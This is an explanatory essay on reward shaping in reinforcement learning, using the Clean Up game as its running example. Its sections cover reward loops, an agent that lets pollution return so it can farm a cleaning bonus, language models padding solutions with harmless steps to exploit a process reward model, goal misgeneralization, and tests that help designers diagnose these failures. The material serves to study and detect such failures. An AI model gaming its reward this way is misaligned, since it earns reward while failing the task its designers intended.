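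Circling takes balance and steering, so the agent did not lack skill. In the 1998 account, the bicycle circled its starting point and collected reward for progress without making any. Retellings sometimes obscure this failure. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) describes a bicycle circling the goal, and Forbes and colleagues describe small circles near it.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the end. The agent gets −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal. With an extra 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Potential-based shaping would also subtract 3 for the step back, so the round trip would lose 2, as it did without the bonus.

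ELLA blocks such loops more bluntly, by rewarding each small task at most once per episode. In Clean Up, a designer could similarly reward each agent for only the first 30 units of waste it cleans. That is enough for an untrained agent to practice cleaning, and after that it can earn more reward only by eating apples. But far more waste arrives in an episode than the capped bonus covers, so the bonus gives agents no reason to clean most of it.

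The closest match to the circling bicycle in Clean Up is an agent that lets pollution return so that it can clear it again. In the 2018 game, an agent that cared only about a flat bonus would lose nothing by letting the river fill almost to the 40% limit, where new waste stops arriving. At 0.5 units per step, a river with room for 100 more units takes 200 steps to fill, so the agent can stay away that long and still clear every unit for the bonus later. The agent would still earn a large bonus, even though the river would be filthy most of the time and hardly any apples would grow.

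A large bonus can also keep agents cleaning while apples go uneaten, as it did above the 0.90 threshold in the invented five-agent river.

A designer can check whether the reward is at fault by replacing the agent with a simple scripted policy, such as one that cleans when pollution passes 10% and otherwise eats. If the trained agent earns more from apples and bonuses combined than the script does, but eats fewer apples, the reward favours the wrong policy, and more training would only reinforce that policy.

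Language models can exploit rewards for intermediate steps in much the same way. In *Stop Summation*, Jie Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn mathematics from a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. The learner usually maximises the sum of its future step scores. If a sound solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, its total is 3.6. Adding ten harmless restatements that score 0.8 each raises the total to 11.6, although the answer is no better.

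Cheng and colleagues report that training on the sum collapsed almost from the start, because the models learned to produce high-scoring steps. They replaced the sum with the lowest of the future scores, which gives the padded solution 0.8 and the short one 0.9. Models trained this way reasoned about as well as models rewarded for correct final answers, and needed 30% of the training steps. The best model was also trained with 10% verifiable rewards, which come from checking final answers. It scored 82.5% on the AMC23 competition problems and averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks.

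### Learners that settle too early

The agents may never learn to mix cleaning and eating, even if doing so would earn the most reward. An agent that finds the bonus long before its first apple may become very good at cleaning and stop trying anything else.

Suppose the bonus is 0.01 per unit of waste removed and an agent removes 0.2 units per step. It earns 0.002 per step, but would earn about 0.3 if it divided its time between the river and the orchard. To discover this, it has to walk ten cells away from the waste. If its current policy takes each of those steps only 1% of the time and otherwise turns back, it will complete the walk about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Indirect routes improve the odds, but the agent can't learn from the reward for apples if it never reaches them.

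Devlin and Kudenko's misleading potential similarly kept every pair of agents from the best equilibrium, although it left the equilibria unchanged.

The scripted policy from the previous test would now earn *more* total reward than the trained agent. As a second check, the designer can start some episodes with the agent in a ripe orchard and let it keep learning under the same rewards. If the agent starts to eat and its total reward rises, it was stuck. Lowering the bonus at this stage might not help, because the agent would still have no experience of apples.

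### Keys that are no longer useful

Agents can also learn a good policy in training and then pursue the subgoal in situations where it is no longer useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agents received a reward for each chest they opened and nothing for picking up keys.

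The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't report how often it occurred.

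Agents in this experiment received no bonus for keys, so removing a bonus doesn't guarantee that agents will treat a subgoal only as a means. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to seek keys partly because keys were more common than chests and were correlated with reward in training. A cleaning bonus strengthens both conditions because it rewards cleaning immediately and often.

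*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. Agents collect apples while monsters chase them, and can pick up shields for protection. In the test, agents trained on 25-step episodes took more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Monsters are a threat for most of a short episode, so agents trained on short episodes had little practice in situations where shields no longer mattered.

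*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests and compares the goal of collecting only chests with the goal of collecting keys as well. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour. An agent that values keys may collect them a little too early, but it still goes on to the chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the two goals lead to different behaviour, because collecting every key requires long detours.

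The ordinary Clean Up river resembles the mazes with few keys. Waste keeps arriving and some agent has to remove it, so an agent that cleans to get apples will often act the same as one that values cleaning itself. A good score in the normal game is therefore weak evidence of which kind of agent the designer has trained.

Langosco and colleagues also note that agents with a badly specified reward score highly on that reward, whereas their own agents scored poorly on the reward they had trained with. This difference helps with diagnosis. If a bonus has faded to zero and the agents then neglect apples in an unfamiliar version of the game, they are scoring poorly on the reward they last trained on, so the problem lies in what they learned from it.

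### What counts as a trained network's objective

A designer can say exactly which reward a policy network was trained on, but nothing in the network has to correspond to a list of things it values. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) note in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* that the inner decisions of most modern agents are hard to interpret even with full access to their weights.

One alternative is to look at behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's behavioural objective as the reward it appears to optimise, including in unfamiliar situations. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One assumes that the agent is trying to reach some goal, and the other that it follows an arbitrary rule for each position. They call the agent goal-directed if the goal explanation makes the observed path more probable.

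They calculated this for a small grid world. One policy kept heading for the goal's old position after the goal moved. The goal explanation had a probability of more than 0.999 in this case, so the policy was pursuing a goal, but the wrong one. For a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and the researchers add that systems with several agents don't fit the framework naturally.

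On this definition, a "fundamental objective" is the simplest goal that predicts what the agent does across many situations. In Clean Up, a designer might ask whether valuing apples alone explains an agent's choices, or whether the agent must also value removing waste, say at a tenth of an apple per unit. The answer can be a matter of degree. The agents with shields, for instance, behaved as if they valued shields somewhat more than they should have.

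An actor-critic agent, such as one trained with A3C or PPO, also has two trained parts whose objectives may differ. The critic estimates the expected return, and the actor chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues trained such an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the critic gave its highest values to positions near that wall, with no noticeable difference when the coin wasn't there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Although the agent was trained to get the coin, its critic had learned to value the wall and its actor had learned to move right. Predicting a cleaning agent's behavior from its value estimates might therefore give the wrong answer.

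### Whether agents pursue their reward

Many researchers talk about the reward function as though it became the agent's goal. Forbes and colleagues, for example, describe agents that "hack" a shaping reward at the expense of the true one. On this view, an agent trained on apples plus a bonus pursues each in proportion to the reward it gives, and the designer has to get the sum of the two rewards right.

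Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this view in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He claimed that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the agent's action, and that the resulting habits and inclinations need not include a desire for reward. An agent rewarded for cleaning might come to seek waste, walk to the river whenever it sees no apples, or fire at anything brown.

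How these algorithms learn supports part of Turner's argument. A3C, for example, adjusts the probability of the action just taken. The policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. If a bonus worth 50 apples lies in a corner that no agent visits, it has no effect on them.

The keys-and-chests agents are also hard for the simplest form of the opposing view to explain, because they had never received a reward for a key. Still, reward affects which habits develop. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Turner's account allows for this, since levels with a moved coin reward different habits, but it doesn't predict which habit will dominate or how many such levels are enough. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner unless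 the cheese's position varied over quite a large region during training.

A stronger test would train two groups of agents in different orders, then give both the same final reward for a long time. One group might start with a dirty river and a cleaning bonus, the other with a clean river and plenty of apples. If training makes agents pursue their reward, the two groups should end up behaving alike, even on unusual rivers that neither has seen. If reward builds habits, they could behave identically in the normal game but differently on unusual rivers.

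Another test would separate knowing about a reward from having received it. Agents could train on many versions of Clean Up in which a sign shows the reward for each action, and then meet a new combination, such as no reward for clearing waste and double reward for apples. Agents that pursue reward should change their behaviour as soon as they see the sign, whereas agents with fixed habits should change only after they have acted under the new rewards and learned from the results. An immediate change would still be consistent with Turner's view, because following the sign could itself be a habit that training rewarded.

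In the meantime, both accounts are reasons to include some training episodes in which cleaning the river is useless. Those episodes change which policy earns the most and give agents practice at leaving the river alone.

### Keeping two sets of accounts

Tests of a trained agent should start with records from its training. For each agent, let $U$ be the unshaped return and $B$ the total bonus in an episode. The bonus's share of the total is

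$$\frac{B}{U+B}.$$

An agent that eats 300 apples and removes 100 units of waste gets 0.3% of its reward from the bonus if the bonus is 0.01 per unit, and 25% if it is 1. A novice agent in an empty orchard gets all its reward from the bonus, as intended, but that share should fall once apples appear.

The more serious warning is a total reward that rises while the harvest falls. Suppose an agent goes from 200 apples and 50 in bonuses to 150 apples and 120 in bonuses. Its total rises from 250 to 270, so a chart of training reward would show progress even though the agent eats a quarter fewer apples.

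A designer should keep separate records for each agent, because a group average can hide one agent whose reward comes entirely from bonuses. The designer should also record average pollution and the number of ripe apples left uneaten. If pollution is high while the bonus stays steady, agents may be letting waste build up. Many uneaten apples and a clean river suggest that agents are cleaning too much.

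These records can reveal a bad reward, but they can't show what the agent would do elsewhere. For example, once the designer has annealed the bonus to zero, the bonus's share of the reward is zero for every agent, including one that still cleans out of habit.

### Switching the bonus off

Removing the bonus and checking for a few episodes whether the trained agents still clean is an almost worthless test of their goals if they are no longer learning. Their actions depend on their observations and their network weights, and in most of these systems the bonus only affects the weights during training. A frozen policy therefore acts the same way with or without the bonus, so an agent whose goal is to remove waste and an agent that cleans only to get apples will both keep cleaning.

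A frozen policy can still respond to a change in the bonus if the agent's observations include its recent rewards or a signal that the bonus is available.

For other agents, the designer has to leave learning on. In a group, an agent that cleans only for apples may then learn that it can eat more by leaving the cleaning to others. It stops cleaning because of the incentive obstacle, but a careless observer might conclude that it had been working for the bonus.

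Running the test with one agent alone on the map avoids this confusion, because no other agent is there to clean the river. If the agent was already cleaning for apples, its behaviour and unshaped return should stay about the same. If it was cleaning too much, it should gradually clean less and eat more. An increase in apples after the bonus ends therefore suggests that the bonus had distorted its policy. An agent trained in a group may need to train alone before the test.

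The test must also run long enough for agents to change their habits. One way to judge this is to train a comparison agent on the cleaning bonus alone, with no reward for apples, and give it the same test. If this agent takes five million steps to change, we can learn very little about the other agents from a test of one million steps. Policies also drift for other reasons, so it helps to keep training a copy with the bonus on.

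### Changing what cleaning does

More informative tests change the game so that the two kinds of agent should behave differently. The predictions below assume that the agent can notice the change.

| Change to the game | Agent that cleans for apples | Agent that cleans for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus off, learning on, agent alone | Cleans as before and eats as before | Slowly cleans less and eats more |
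| Apples grow however dirty the river is | Stays in the orchard | Keeps leaving ripe apples to clean |
| Cleaning takes longer | Stops when a trip costs more apples than it brings | Continues beyond that point |
| Scripted players do all the cleaning | Stays in the orchard | Goes to the river and competes for waste |

A designer could cut the link between river and apples by letting apples regrow with probability 0.015 at every pollution level, which is half the best rate in the 2025 study. Some apples should keep growing because an agent that cleaned to get apples would otherwise have nothing better to do, and might keep cleaning to try to make them grow back.

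When others do all the cleaning, the desirable result is for the tested agent to free-ride. An agent that cares about apples has no reason to clean a river that is already clean, even if it values the whole group's harvest. Melting Pot's altruists, which mostly clean and rarely eat, would be suitable companions for this test.

An agent might fail all these tests out of habit, without flexibly seeking waste. We can check for this by moving the river to the other side of the map. An agent that seeks waste should find the new river, while one with a fixed routine may go to the old place and fire at the ground. *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly requires that an agent keep its skills in the new situation and perform some demanding task almost perfectly before we say it has the wrong goal.

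### Raising the cost

Experiments on animals often measure motivation by making a reward harder to get. Mao and colleagues describe designs in which an animal has to respond 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times for successive rewards. The point where the animal gives up, called the break point, indicates how much the reward matters to it.

The same method can put a number on how much an agent values cleaning. Suppose that an agent alone on a map has a small orchard that yields 0.1 apples per step whatever the state of the river. It can also make a trip of 60 steps that clears 100 units of waste and brings in 20 apples from a larger orchard. If the designer adds $e$ steps to the trip, an agent that counts only apples should keep making it while

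$$\frac{20}{60+e} > 0.1,$$

which means until $e$ reaches 140. An agent that values each unit of waste at a tenth of an apple gets the equivalent of 30 apples from the trip and should continue until $e$ reaches 240. The break point $e^*$ therefore gives the value $v$ of removing one unit:

$$v = \frac{0.1\,(60+e^*) - 20}{100}.$$

The added disincentive has to be something the agent can experience, such as a longer path or waste that takes more shots to clear. Subtracting reward for each shot would have no effect on a frozen policy that doesn't observe its rewards.

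Mao and colleagues ran a cost test on agents that could help a partner. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent could eat only yellow fruit and could not reach the trees, and only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs succeeded. The tall agent couldn't see which fruit was yellow. It helped by picking a yellow fruit that its partner had failed to get, then dropping it for the partner to eat.

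The researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit so that the tall agent would have to give up food to help. It could eat well on the red side but found nothing to eat while crossing. It trained with deserts of size 0 and odd sizes from 1 to 15, and was tested on even sizes from 0 to 20. Its weights were fixed during testing, but its network had a memory, so it could still adapt to a new desert within an episode.

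Three tall agents trained with an inequity-aversion penalty, which lowered their reward when they had recently eaten more than their partner. The penalty's weight $\beta$ was 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. As the desert grew, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping altogether. The test ranked the agents in the order of their training weights, which is encouraging because the researchers knew the correct ranking in this case.

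However, the tall agent may have lost less reward in the desert than it seems. The penalty compares running totals that shrink by only 2.5% per step, so one fruit adds up to 40 times its value to the tall agent's total over time. If the agent stays ahead of its partner, the penalties for eating that fruit come to 10 times its value for agent C and 30 times for agent A. An agent in that position therefore loses little by spending time where it can't eat. C still stopped helping, so distance must have mattered, perhaps because longer trips are harder to learn.

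Mao and colleagues also say that they can't yet draw conclusions about the agents' motives, because they lack a control. An agent might keep helping only because it is inflexible and ignores all costs. To rule this out, they would need to raise the cost of something unrelated to helping and check that the agent responds. They doubt that their agents would pass this test, and think the agents probably wouldn't even behave differently if the short agent were gone.

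The same control is easy to add in Clean Up. The designer can offer two orchards and gradually lengthen the path to one of them. An agent that gives up the distant orchard but keeps walking just as far to clean, even after cleaning stops increasing its apple harvest, is treating waste differently from apples. If it also keeps visiting the distant orchard, the designer has learned only that it ignores distance, and should train it on more varied maps before testing it again.
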